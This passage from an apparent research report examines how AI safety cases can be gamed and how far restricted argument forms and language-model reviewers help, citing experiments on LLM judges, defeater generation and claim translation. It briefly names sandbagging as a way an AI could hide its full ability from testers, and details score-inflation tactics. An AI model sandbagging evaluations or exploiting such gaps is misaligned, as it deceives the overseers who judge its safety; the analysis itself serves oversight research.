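Participants also described a way to inflate confidence without using probabilities. An author can often reword a positive claim as a defeater, or the reverse. For example, "the monitoring covers all customers" becomes "the monitoring may miss some customers", and the same evidence is given as the answer. Diemert and colleagues warn that a case full of such defeaters might artificially increase confidence. One published measure is the share of defeaters that have been resolved, so an author can raise a case's score from four of five to nine of ten by rewording five well-supported claims as resolved defeaters, while the one unresolved problem remains.

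Despite these doubts, 17 of the 19 said assessing confidence had helped their projects, usually through reviews and defeaters. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers and other stakeholders. Only six had used them to support a decision to deploy, the use that gives a developer the most reason to inflate a score.

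## What a restricted set of argument forms blocks and what it leaves open

A regulator can restrict the argument instead of adjusting the score, by accepting only safety cases built from a fixed list of steps or templates. Among the main proposals, Assurance 2.0 fixes the kinds of reasoning step, GSN patterns fix the outline of an argument, and some AI templates also sort claims and evidence into set types. Their inventors mostly wanted clearer and more reusable safety cases. Whether a restriction would also hold back a developer trying to raise a score depends on what it requires the developer to write down.

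### The six blocks

In a traditional, free-form safety case, an author may link any claims in any way. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived five standard steps from the structure of real cases. Assurance 2.0 allows only these five and a sixth, the exact defeater, which Bloomfield and Rushby added later.

| Block | What it does | Use in the cyber example |
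|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | Defines "unacceptable cyber risk" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Separates conventional from novel attacks |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Uses hacking tasks in place of real attacks |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Combines the scores on two sets of tasks |
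| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to an item of evidence | Cites the evaluation report |
| Exact defeater | Supports a claim by refuting its exact opposite | Refutes "better prompts would lift the score past the threshold" |

Every step must also be deductive, which means that if the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true, the parent claim cannot be false:

```
(sideclaim AND subclaim 1 AND ... AND subclaim n)  implies  parent claim
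```

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when subclaims only "strongly suggest" their parent claim, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. The missing condition usually belongs in the sideclaim. A sideclaim is logically another subclaim, but they keep it separate because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

To pass, an argument must be valid and sound. Validity concerns only form, and with so few kinds of step, software can check it from the diagram. Everything must connect, there must be one top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or in something the author has marked as an assumption or a residual doubt. Soundness also requires true premises, which a person has to judge because the software doesn't interpret the claims. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool, Clarissa, treats every step as sound until a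 user attaches a defeater to it, so a reviewer who does nothing leaves the same record as one who checked every step and agreed.

To use evidence, the author first claims something measured (what the test found), then something useful (what the finding means for safety), and has to justify the move between them. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap with bomber damage in the Second World War. The returning planes had the fewest bullet holes around the engines, which seemed a reason to put armour elsewhere. Abraham Wald saw that the data covered only planes that had survived, so hits to the engines were the most likely to bring a plane down.

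They also recommend asking how well the evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false:

```
Good's measure = log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmless model would score below the danger threshold 95% of the time. If the testers used weak prompts, a dangerous model might also score low 60% of the time, so a low score would be only about 1.6 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If the testers worked hard to draw out the model's abilities, and a dangerous model would score low only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 19. The reported score is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who has to estimate how often a dangerous model would score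 low has to ask how the testing was done.

### Patterns and templates

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) explains that a block covers one step, whereas a GSN pattern covers a whole argument of a familiar type. The conditions under which a whole argument holds are harder to state, so patterns come with critical questions that the author should consider. A question is weaker than a sideclaim because an author can consider it without writing anything down.

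Researchers have also proposed software that checks how authors fill in patterns. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon's 2015 survey of twenty papers on making safety arguments more formal, describes a scheme by Yutaka Matsuno and Kenji Taguchi in which each blank in a pattern accepts only one type of entry. The checker would reject "Railway hazards" in a blank meant for a system's name, and could limit a percentage to between 0 and 100. In the cyber example, it would catch a danger threshold of 140% on the hacking tasks, but it would accept either 40% or 90%, even though that choice may decide whether the system passes.

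The January 2026 templates from Lee and colleagues address faults specific to AI safety cases. In the 112 studies they reviewed, authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without showing that the baseline itself was safe. Many did not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, and at most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues therefore require anyone filling in a template to state the comparators and thresholds, the standards for evidence, and the events that would trigger a new review.

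Their own worked example shows how much freedom an author still has after declaring all this. An AI model replaces one of two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the safety claim is that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and AI-human pairs in 2.8%, against an acceptance threshold of 5%. If the threshold limits the difference between the two rates, the AI-human pairs could have reached 8%, nearly three times the human rate, and passed. If it limits the rate itself, they could still have passed while doing worse than the human pairs. Under either reading, two reviewers who agree on the wrong score count as consistent.

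The permitted "guideline-based" argument has even less content. Its author states that the system follows the developer's safety framework and that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risk. Lee and colleagues correctly classify this as deductive, since the conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the second premise contains everything a reviewer would want the developer to prove.

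### The cyber example in blocks

The diagram recasts the cyber template from Goemans and colleagues under the Assurance 2.0 rules, following one scenario down to its evidence.

```
Claim: deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk
|
| DECOMPOSITION by kind of attack
|   Sideclaim 1: the two kinds cover all attacks, and two
|   acceptable risks add up to an acceptable risk
|
+-- Claim: novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk
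|     DECOMPOSITION into detection, revision and shutdown
|
+-- Claim: conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk
    |
    | CONCRETION of "unacceptable"
    |   Sideclaim 2: help is acceptable if it lifts no
    |   attacker to a higher tier of skill
    |
    Claim: the system lifts no attacker to a higher tier
    |
    | DECOMPOSITION by attacker, method and target
    |   Sideclaim 3: a system that gives no such help in the
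    |   easiest scenarios gives none in the others
    |
    Claim: it does not lift a non-expert attacking infrastructure
    |
    | SUBSTITUTION of hacking tasks for real attacks
    |   Sideclaim 4: tasks and threshold predict real ability
    |
    Claim: the system cannot reach the threshold on the tasks
    |
    | SUBSTITUTION of a test result for an ability
    |   Sideclaim 5: the testers brought out its full ability
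    |
    Claim: the system scored below the threshold
      EVIDENCE INCORPORATION: evaluation report
```

A calculation block would fit where the developer combines the scores for finding weaknesses and for exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues warn that such totals can miss interactions between skills, so the block's sideclaim would have to establish that this total does not. An exact defeater could support Sideclaim 5.

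The novel-attack branch gains the steps that Barrett and colleagues had to supply. The conventional branch had looked much stronger, but it also has gaps.

The original template states only the half of Sideclaim 1 that is true by definition. It omits the other half, that the risks also stay under the limit when combined. The parent claim needs this condition because it concerns total cyber risk, and two risks that each fall just under a limit can exceed it together. Goemans and colleagues do state the condition one level up, where they combine cyber risk with other dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would require it here too, since a decomposition over hazards has to consider them both singly and in combination.

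Sideclaim 2 is a definition that the template does not argue for. Under this definition, an expert who uses the system to attack ten times as many targets stays in the same tier, so this help counts as acceptable. Goemans and colleagues list larger-scale attacks as a topic for further research. Because the definition is a sideclaim within the argument, a reviewer can reject it for leaving out scale.

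Sideclaim 3 replaces the template's inductive reasoning that a system useless for the easiest attacks is "unlikely" to be dangerous elsewhere. To make the step deductive, the sideclaim has to drop "unlikely", and the resulting claim is doubtful. Experts rank attacks by how hard they are for people, but the order may be different for an AI system. A system might be useless at finding software flaws and very good at writing fraudulent emails.

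Sideclaim 5 needs its own argument. Goemans and colleagues split the ways of missing a system's full ability into careless testing and sandbagging, and assume there are no others. The rules allow a branch of the argument to end in an assumption, so the argument passes the validity check even though this one is unsupported.

### What the rules leave to the author

A valid argument can use the same word in two senses. Graydon gives a short computer proof whose premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that whatever is true of banks in this respect is true of the Desert Bank. The proof's conclusion is that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A developer could do the same with "non-expert", using it to mean a member of the public in the claim but a computer science student in the experiments that set the threshold. The students would score higher, which would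 raise the threshold, and each step of the argument would still have a permitted form.

The rules constrain scope and acceptable risk just as little. A concretion block makes the author define "unacceptable", which is better than leaving the word vague, but a lax definition fits the block as well as a strict one. A developer that chooses the definition can therefore choose one under which its system's risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that someone outside the safety case has to make, partly by weighing benefits. They use a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.

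A deeper problem is that no list of threats can be shown to be complete. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) write an ordinary safety inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where the dots stand for exceptions not yet listed. They sort exceptions into three types: those that contradict the claim, those that cast doubt on the evidence, and those that describe conditions in which the claim may be false even though the evidence is accurate. These types help people search for exceptions but can't show that they have found them all. Listing methods of cyberattack is harder still because governments may keep some secret, a possibility that Goemans and colleagues record as a defeater.

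Graydon makes a related point about lists of hazards. Most safety arguments reason that because the developer looked for hazards competently and dealt with those it found, it has dealt with all of them. This is inductive, since an accident from a hazard nobody thought of would refute it. An author can make the step deductive by changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified", but Graydon says this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting such a sideclaim with evidence that the developer diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This is sensible advice, but the support for the sideclaim then depends on the same inductive step, from having looked carefully to having found everything.

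Evidence that the developer leaves out isn't in the diagram, so a check on the diagram can't find it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one set of hacking tasks, and its scores on different sets are independent. If the developer can run five sets and report whichever result looks best, instead of having to name one set in advance, the chance of reporting a score below the threshold rises from 30% to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A reviewer using Good's measure would find the problem only if they knew about the other four sets. Goemans and colleagues propose outside validation of the tasks, or an agreed standard for choosing them. Both are rules about evidence, not about argument forms.

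Restricting argument forms also doesn't settle who reviews a safety case, and a case built from ready-made components depends on whoever approved those components too. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want authors to build arguments largely from "theories", which are separately documented accounts of why a method works, such as why a kind of software test shows that a program contains no unintended functions. Reviewers of a safety case would not normally re-examine a widely accepted theory, which saves them time, but an error in the theory would affect every safety case that uses it.

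In the best available count of real errors, William Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three industrial safety arguments. Graydon reviewed their categories and concluded that none was strictly a formal fallacy, the only kind that software can detect from an argument's form alone.

| Fallacy | Instances | Would a required sideclaim raise the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons for the claim | 16 | Often |
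| Misleading or ambiguous language | 10 | No |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | No |
| Red herring | 5 | Rarely |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | Yes |
| Wrong conclusion drawn | 3 | Often |
| Assuming the whole shares a property of its parts | 2 | Yes |

The last column is an inference, not a finding by Greenwell or Graydon. If it is right, sideclaims would prompt a reviewer to ask the right question about roughly 25 of the 45 errors, and software alone would have caught few or none. Three arguments are a small sample, and Greenwell and colleagues counted errors regardless of their cause. An author who is trying to mislead would presumably favour the types of error that the rules don't cover.

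### Why a closed route may lead to another

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, formulated his law in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar wording about measures and targets is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and each has a counterpart in scored safety cases:

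- In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest values also selects for noise. The safety cases with the best scores will include many that happened to get a lenient reviewer.
- In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes. A score of 0.9 may go with careful work when nobody is aiming at it, and tell a regulator little when every developer needs 0.99.
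- In the causal variant, the measure and the goal go together only because something else produces both. Careful engineers may write explicit sideclaims and also build safe systems, but making careless engineers write sideclaims would not make their systems safe.
- In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal learns what the measure rewards and supplies it. This is gaming as defined here.

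A rule that restricts argument forms is most vulnerable to the causal variant, which can occur without bad intent. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that an assurance case cannot create the reasons a system is safe, which have to come from its design. They add that it may be impossible to find such reasons afterwards for systems built with machine learning, which lack the structure that could supply them.

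In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of where the effort goes next, which Goodhart's law does not predict. In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, paying more for one draws effort away from the rest. They mention the worry that teachers paid by test results will neglect whatever the tests leave out. They conclude that a flat wage can be better than a bonus when important work is hard to measure, and that an employer can restrict what workers may do as well as change what it pays them for.

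Neither Goodhart nor Holmström and Milgrom wrote about safety cases, so applying the model here means treating each way of gaming as a task, a higher score as the pay, and a list of permitted argument forms as a restriction on tasks.

Suppose a developer has three ways to inflate a score. Hiding a gap in the argument's structure adds 10 points, defining the claim loosely adds 9, and selecting favorable evidence adds 7. The regulator then requires a form of argument that makes it impossible to hide the gap. How much this reduces the inflation depends on how many of the three methods the developer can use at once.

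| Routes the developer can afford | Inflation before the ban | Inflation after the ban | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Two | 19 (10 + 9) | 16 (9 + 7) | 3 |
| All three | 26 | 16 | 10 |

If the developer has the budget for only one route, it moves to the next best and the ban achieves almost nothing. If it was already using all three, the ban removes the full 10 points and no gaming shifts to the other routes. The ban's effect therefore depends on the developer's costs, which the regulator usually can't observe.

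Most real cases probably lie in between, and a two-route version of Holmström and Milgrom's model shows how. Let each unit of effort on either route add one point, and let efforts x and y cost the developer

```
cost = x²/2 + y²/2 + g·x·y      (g between 0 and 1)
```

g measures how far the routes compete, for instance for the same staff. The developer expands each route until one more unit uses resources worth as much as the point it gains, which gives x = y = 1/(1 + g). If the regulator closes the second route, the developer expands the first to 1. This increase, g/(1 + g), is g times the gaming that the ban removed, so g is the share of that gaming that moves to the first route. At g = 0 nothing moves and inflation halves from 2 to 1. At g = 0.5 half of it moves and inflation falls from 1.33 to 1. At g = 1 all of it moves and inflation stays at 1.

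For a frontier AI developer, g is probably low for anything that only involves drafting. Writing a laxer definition takes an afternoon and doesn't stop another employee from leaving out a sideclaim. g is higher for evidence, since running many sets of tests to report the best one takes engineers and computing time. Considering only staff and computing time, this suggests that a ban on structural gaming would eliminate more gaming than it shifted elsewhere.

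When there is a pass mark, a developer needs to inflate its score only enough to reach it. Suppose all three routes are easy to use. A developer whose honest score is 8 points short would use the hidden gap, and after the ban it would use the lax definition instead and still pass. So would any developer up to 16 points short. The ban stops only those between 16 and 26 points short, which have the least safe systems or the weakest evidence. Stopping them is worthwhile, but a regulator who looked only at how many developers passed might conclude that the ban had done little. Building codes in New Zealand and England, where governments changed the balance between prescriptive and outcome-based rules, offer a real-world test of how far such shifts go.

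### Whether an explicit sideclaim is easier to catch

Defenders of restriction can accept that developers will still game safety cases, but argue that it is better for them to do so through explicit sideclaims than through omitted conditions. A developer who writes "all relevant threats have been identified" is on record with a statement that a later incident could prove false, whereas one who omits the condition has not lied. Reviewers also have a specific sentence to doubt, instead of having to notice that something is missing. Because the same few sideclaims would recur across developers, a regulator could learn what good support for each looks like. Bloomfield and Rushby add that fixed steps reduce the "bewilderment of choice" for authors and make safety cases more predictable.

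The arithmetic only partly supports this argument. Suppose the hidden gap worth 10 points now has to appear as a sideclaim, and a reviewer strikes it out half the time, so its expected value falls to 5. If the developer has the resources to use all three routes, expected inflation drops from 26 to 21. If it can use only one, it switches to the definition worth 9, and inflation drops by only one point.

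Restricting argument forms could do more by freeing reviewers' time. Rushby argued in 2010 that mechanical checks on the logic would save scarce expert attention for the parts that need it. If reviewers spent the saved time examining definitions and evidence, and this cut the value of those two routes by a third, to 6 and 4.7, the value available to a developer limited to one route would fall from 10 to 6. Most of that drop would come from closer review of the two routes, which the rule doesn't restrict.

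Graydon doubts that the time can be saved. Reviewers cannot examine the leaves alone, because whether a premise is good enough depends on how the argument uses it. He gives the example of a software task's running time, measured on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the task. The figure looks fine by itself, and only a reader who traces it through the argument will see the mistake. He also describes how an author can use a permitted form to assert a rule that links an irrelevant premise to the conclusion. If software then calculates confidence in the conclusion, the irrelevant premise raises it.

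Graydon's main complaint is that none of the twenty papers he surveyed offered substantial evidence that formality improves safety arguments, or even that the errors it could fix are common. He says Rushby was the only author to state plainly that the benefit was a hypothesis. Graydon proposed experiments to settle the matter, such as timing two groups of reviewers, one looking for every kind of fallacy and the other only for those that software can't find. He also wanted to measure whether managers and mechanical engineers could still follow a formal safety argument.

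Part of his critique does not apply to Assurance 2.0, whose claims stay in ordinary language and so should be easier to read than symbolic logic. His point about relocated induction applies in full. Defenders and critics agree that the doubt survives as a sideclaim. They disagree about whether a reviewer who reads "all threats have been identified" will challenge it or accept it without scrutiny, which formal analysis cannot settle.

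### Ready-made arguments in standards

Engineers had a version of this dispute before AI safety cases existed. Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, guidelines that list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. The guidelines specify the evidence developers must produce but not the argument for why it is enough. Rushby regards the argument as implicit, since the committee that wrote the guidelines must have had reasons, and Michael Holloway of NASA has tried to reconstruct it. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though some incidents came from faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover.

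This looks like a strong case for writing the argument into the standard and having developers supply the evidence. Alan Wassyng and colleagues began arguing in this direction in 2011. As Goodenough and colleagues summarise them, they held that safety cases lacked the measurement found in other branches of engineering, and above all an objective, repeatable way to assess confidence. Wassyng and colleagues later proposed argument templates for particular types of product as a form of medical device standard. A template written by a committee would also take away several choices that the six blocks leave to the developer, including the list of threats and the definition of acceptable risk.

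The objection is that such a template is only as good as the experience behind it. Rushby accepts that codified practice works well when new systems resemble old ones, but thinks it is weak for new kinds of system and new methods of assurance. DO-178C allows developers to use alternative methods if they explain how these meet the objectives, but that is hard when the guidelines don't include the reasoning behind them. A published argument would help by showing developers which step a new method has to replace.

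Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position and argue that templates should be derived from a tested theory. Their report discusses Holloway's example of a father who wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument covers Tim's licence, his accident record, his reputation, and possible distractions in his life. All four topics seem reasonable, but the father can't tell whether they are the right ones or whether they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would choose the topics using an outside account, with statistics, of what makes young men dangerous drivers. The father could find such an account, but a regulator writing a cyber template would need an equivalent account of which test results predict real attacks. Goemans and colleagues still count the shortage of reliable data on how much AI helps real attackers among the main weaknesses of their argument.

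## Experiments on human and AI reviewers

Only an experiment can show whether a reviewer who reads "all threats have been identified" will challenge it. Most of the relevant experiments have tested language models rather than people. Researchers have had models review safety cases, write them, search them for defeaters and estimate confidence in their leaf claims. These models are old, and several were small or cheap even at the time. Current models would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, but they would also be better at writing a safety case that hides its weaknesses, and none of the experiments measured which improvement matters more.

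### Language models as judges

In November 2025 Yu and colleagues collected five published, human-written assurance cases. They covered a lane management system, an infusion pump for pain relief, an instant-messaging server, a highly automated car and part of Baidu's self-driving software. One case served as a worked example, and four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed the other four as structured text.

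Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard, which lists them from easiest to hardest:

- Argument comprehension: whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence and to the top goal.
- Well-formedness: whether the structure has errors, such as circular arguments, unsupported claims or duplicate labels.
- Expressive sufficiency: whether the argument is complete and clear enough to understand.
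- Argument criticism and defeat: whether the premises together justify the conclusion, and what defeaters could undermine them.

Yu and colleagues rewrote these criteria as predicates, which are labelled statements with blanks for the model to fill in. In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 found a goal with nothing beneath it. Its answer, in shortened form, was:

```
Issue(G3, "Overinfusion" is mitigated)
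Description(1, G3, no evidence or argument shows how)
Suggest(1, G3, add pump tests, hazard analysis or clinical data)
```

The predicates make the model name the faulty element and propose a remedy. No software checks the entries against the case, so the fault may not be real. A fixed form therefore determines what both authors and reviewers have to write down, but does not ensure that it is true.

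Each model received three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one with the predicates and step-by-step instructions, and one that added the worked example. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the real flaws in each case, so they could not count how many the models found. After agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, one of the researchers scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 on informativeness (how concretely it explains its points), coherence (how free it is of invented or nonsensical statements), and usefulness (how much it would help the author).

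The detailed prompts helped a lot. Averaged over the three measures, where lower marks are better, the models scored between 2.9 and 3.6 with the plain prompt and between 1.95 and 2.5 with the worked example. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the reviews were much more specific than useful. With the worked example, the models averaged between 1.1 and 2.05 for informativeness and between 1.9 and 3.9 for usefulness. A board could easily mistake the detail in such a review for thoroughness.

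All four models sometimes made things up. The infusion pump case has two different goals labelled G3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had any support, although the second one did. The models also missed some unsupported goals and some duplicate labels, which ordinary software can find without error. They struggled most with expressive sufficiency, because they didn't have the documents that the cases cited and wrongly flagged the references as problems. A judge without the cited documents can't assess the evidence, which leaves a developer free to game it.

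The models also graded the cases themselves, from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for a totally flawed one. Averaging their grades over the four criteria gives:

| Model | Plain prompt | With steps | With steps and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 3.08 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.61 | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.59 | 3.42 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.09 | 3.39 | 2.96 |

GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt gave the same four cases a grade almost a full point better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Changing only the prompt moved GPT-4.1's grade by 0.64. Yu and colleagues also measured agreement among the models with Fleiss' kappa, which ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so the models agreed on individual cases about as often as chance would predict. A developer who could choose the model and the prompt could therefore get a better grade without changing its safety case.

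None of the five cases was written to deceive a reviewer. The flaws that Yu and colleagues knew about were accidental, such as the duplicate labels and some goals that authors had left unsupported for lack of space in their paper. The experiment shows how these models respond to honest mistakes in small academic examples, but not how often a judge would pass an unsafe system whose developer had worked to get it approved.

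### Generated cases and tidy form

A developer can also have a language model write the safety case. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared 217 cases generated by GPT-4o with 46 written by humans. It treated each case as a graph of linked nodes, where each node is a claim, a strategy or a piece of evidence.

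They concluded that GPT-4o reproduced the content of human cases more reliably than their structure. To measure content, they paired each element of a human case with the most similar element of a generated one and calculated the share of human elements that had a match. This share was 99% in one dataset and 75% in the other. To measure structure, they used the F1 score to check whether the paired elements had the same links. The F1 score combines the share of the model's links that were correct with the share of the correct links it found. GPT-4o scored 0.18 and 0.50 on the two datasets, where 1 is a perfect score.

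The evidence on content is weaker than these percentages suggest. The pairing rule, as Ikhwantri and Marijan define it, sets no minimum similarity, so a generated case with as many elements as the human one can score close to 100% whatever the elements contain. The case sizes fit this explanation. In the first dataset, the generated cases had about 16 elements and the human ones had 12. In the second, the generated cases had 17 elements and the human ones had 24. That is 71% as many, close to the reported 75%. The average text similarity was only 0.04 in the first dataset and 0.11 in the second, where identical texts would score 1.

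The original datasets contained the generated text without links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add them afterwards, which may explain some of the mismatch in structure. A different structure may also be a good one, since two authors can argue soundly for the same system in different ways.

In a second test, they trained graph neural networks, which learn from both the text and the links, to tell generated cases from human ones. They report an F1 score of about 0.94, and their best models reached 0.98. The test set contained 61 generated cases and 11 human ones, so a classifier that labelled every case as generated would score 0.92. The best models did learn to tell the groups apart, because a score of 0.98 corresponds to about two mistakes, while that classifier would make 11.

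Ikhwantri and Marijan's networks may have learned something other than the difference between human and machine reasoning. Of the 46 human cases, 39 came from a single drone project and had a format that none of the generated cases shared. The researchers also acknowledge that the networks may have detected traces of the prompt that added the links. They found that the text of the elements influenced the predictions much more than the links did. They present the classifier as a way to flag documents for closer inspection, not as a measure of quality.

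Even so, the experiment suggests a problem for reviewers who reward tidy form. The features that influenced the classifier were concentrated in high-level goals and strategies in the generated cases, but spread more evenly in the human cases. A rubric that gives marks for a clear top goal, a named strategy and a neat hierarchy would reward the parts that a language model produces most readily. Tidy form used to be some evidence of care, because an author had to work through the argument to produce it. It is much weaker evidence if a model can produce it in a minute. A list of permitted argument forms has the same problem, since a model can fill in the forms just as easily.

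Checking the links between parts of a case takes more work. Ikhwantri and Marijan asked three language models whether pairs of elements from human-written cases belonged together. The models ranked a real link above a false one between 51% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best network trained on human-written cases reached 85%. The language models had at most eight billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could do. It does show that a system can write fluently about an argument without being able to tell which claims support which.

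### Translating claims into logic

Software would need a safety case's claims in a formal language to check the case's logic in more detail than its diagram shows. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, tested whether a language model could translate them. Gemini Pro rewrote 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases, each as a subject, a verb and an object, then turned them back into English for comparison with the originals. About 35% of the claims matched directly and 52% kept their meaning with small differences. The other 36 claims (13%) changed or lost their meaning.

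The errors often removed qualifiers. In one example, the model dropped a clause saying something was necessary to support safe operations. Losing a qualifier can strengthen a claim, for example by turning "safe for vetted customers" into "safe". Software would then check the logic of a stronger claim than the evidence supports. At a 13% error rate, and if errors are independent, a safety case with 20 claims has a more than 90% chance of containing at least one mistranslation.

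Translating back into English catches only some of these errors. In Bloomfield's example, if the model wrongly changed the claim that a threat assessment "is performed" to say that it "is adequate", the back-translation would also read "is adequate". It would match the faulty formal version, so only a person who compared it with the original would notice. The change would make the claim look stronger without any new evidence, because an assessment can be performed badly.

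### Searching for defeaters

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested more directly whether AI can help a sceptical reviewer. They gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it to find every defeater. They used 61 claims about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams, and six claims about the battery of a small drone. Human analysts had found 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

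The model tended to miss defeaters that challenged an assumption behind a claim. For example, one claim about the collider depends on the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but the model did not.

A required sideclaim would turn such an assumption into a written statement, and the model was good at attacking written statements. This suggests that restricted argument forms would help AI reviewers more than human ones. Gohar and Lutz did not test this, because they used the claims as originally written.

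They measured how many known defeaters the model found, but not how many useless ones it produced, though they noticed redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including some about budget constraints. In the drone case, where they had the expertise to judge, they asked for further suggestions and accepted five new defeaters as reasonable. One was that birds, which do attack drones, might attack this one.

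Bloomfield compared the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro found in the report of a project called Hardens. Both lists covered the same main risks, but each included some that the other lacked. He used the overlap to estimate how many defeaters existed in total, as biologists do when they tag fish, release them and see how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch:

```
estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both lists
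```

The overlap between two models' lists of about 40 defeaters gave an estimate of about 70 in total. Bloomfield said the number itself was not meaningful and offered it as a hint of a possible method. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but he notes that the models may share weaknesses from their training data. If both tend to miss the same defeaters, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, which makes the list look more complete than it is. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they did find its general class.

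He also warned about the effect on the person using the tool. Anything might be a defeater, so a long generated list can hide the few that matter, and checking the list can take the place of thinking. Long lists would also make it easier to pad a safety case with defeaters that are simple to answer.

### Grading the defeaters

One defence would be to grade defeaters for quality before counting them. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate this grading with 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had generated in an earlier study, 75 about a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 about the Large Hadron Collider. Two human experts had scored each defeater's explanation of what was wrong, where and why, giving each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

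The experts often disagreed. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same mark in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Because both gave mostly 2s, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 57%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was therefore slightly negative:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57)
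      = −0.02
```

Across both systems and all three parts of the defeaters, kappa never exceeded 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier, mainly on defeaters that the experts agreed about, and tested it on the disputed ones. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, but this figure seems to count a match with either expert as correct, which makes the test easy. Measured against one expert at a time, the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

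The classifier's high marks are more worrying. It gave the top mark to the "what" and "why" parts of the disputed defeaters 92% of the time, while the two experts did so 55% and 68% of the time. A grader that gives nearly everything full marks can't stop a developer from padding a case with weak defeaters, and its consistency would make the result look objective.

### NASA's survey of the evidence

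*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, May 2025), a survey for NASA, found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed using models to generate arguments, six to generate defeaters and four to translate parts of arguments into formal language, and some proposed more than one use. Eight evaluated how well their method worked, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had demonstrated efficacy.

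Four of the works quizzed a model about safety case notation, for example by asking how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in public online manuals, and knowing them doesn't make a person or a model able to judge an argument. Six tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been repeating what they had seen. They were also small and academic, leaving out much of what real certification requires. Some studies compared several models or prompts, which can show which one is best but not whether any is good enough.

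They also questioned whether some published defeaters are defeaters at all. A power failure, for example, is a hazard that ordinary safety analysis should already cover. The same doubt applies to the new defeaters from the drone experiment, which all describe physical events such as a component failure or a missed waypoint. Finding them is useful, but it takes a different skill from noticing that a conclusion does not follow from its premises.

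The later experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Rohlinger and colleagues don't fully answer these objections, because both relied on human opinions of the models' output, without an independent record of which flaws were real. Graydon and Lehman also suggested a simpler comparison. Since models may have absorbed common patterns of defeaters, researchers could give human reviewers a checklist of those patterns and see whether the reviewers do as well as the models. None of these experiments tried this.

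### A panel of simulated experts

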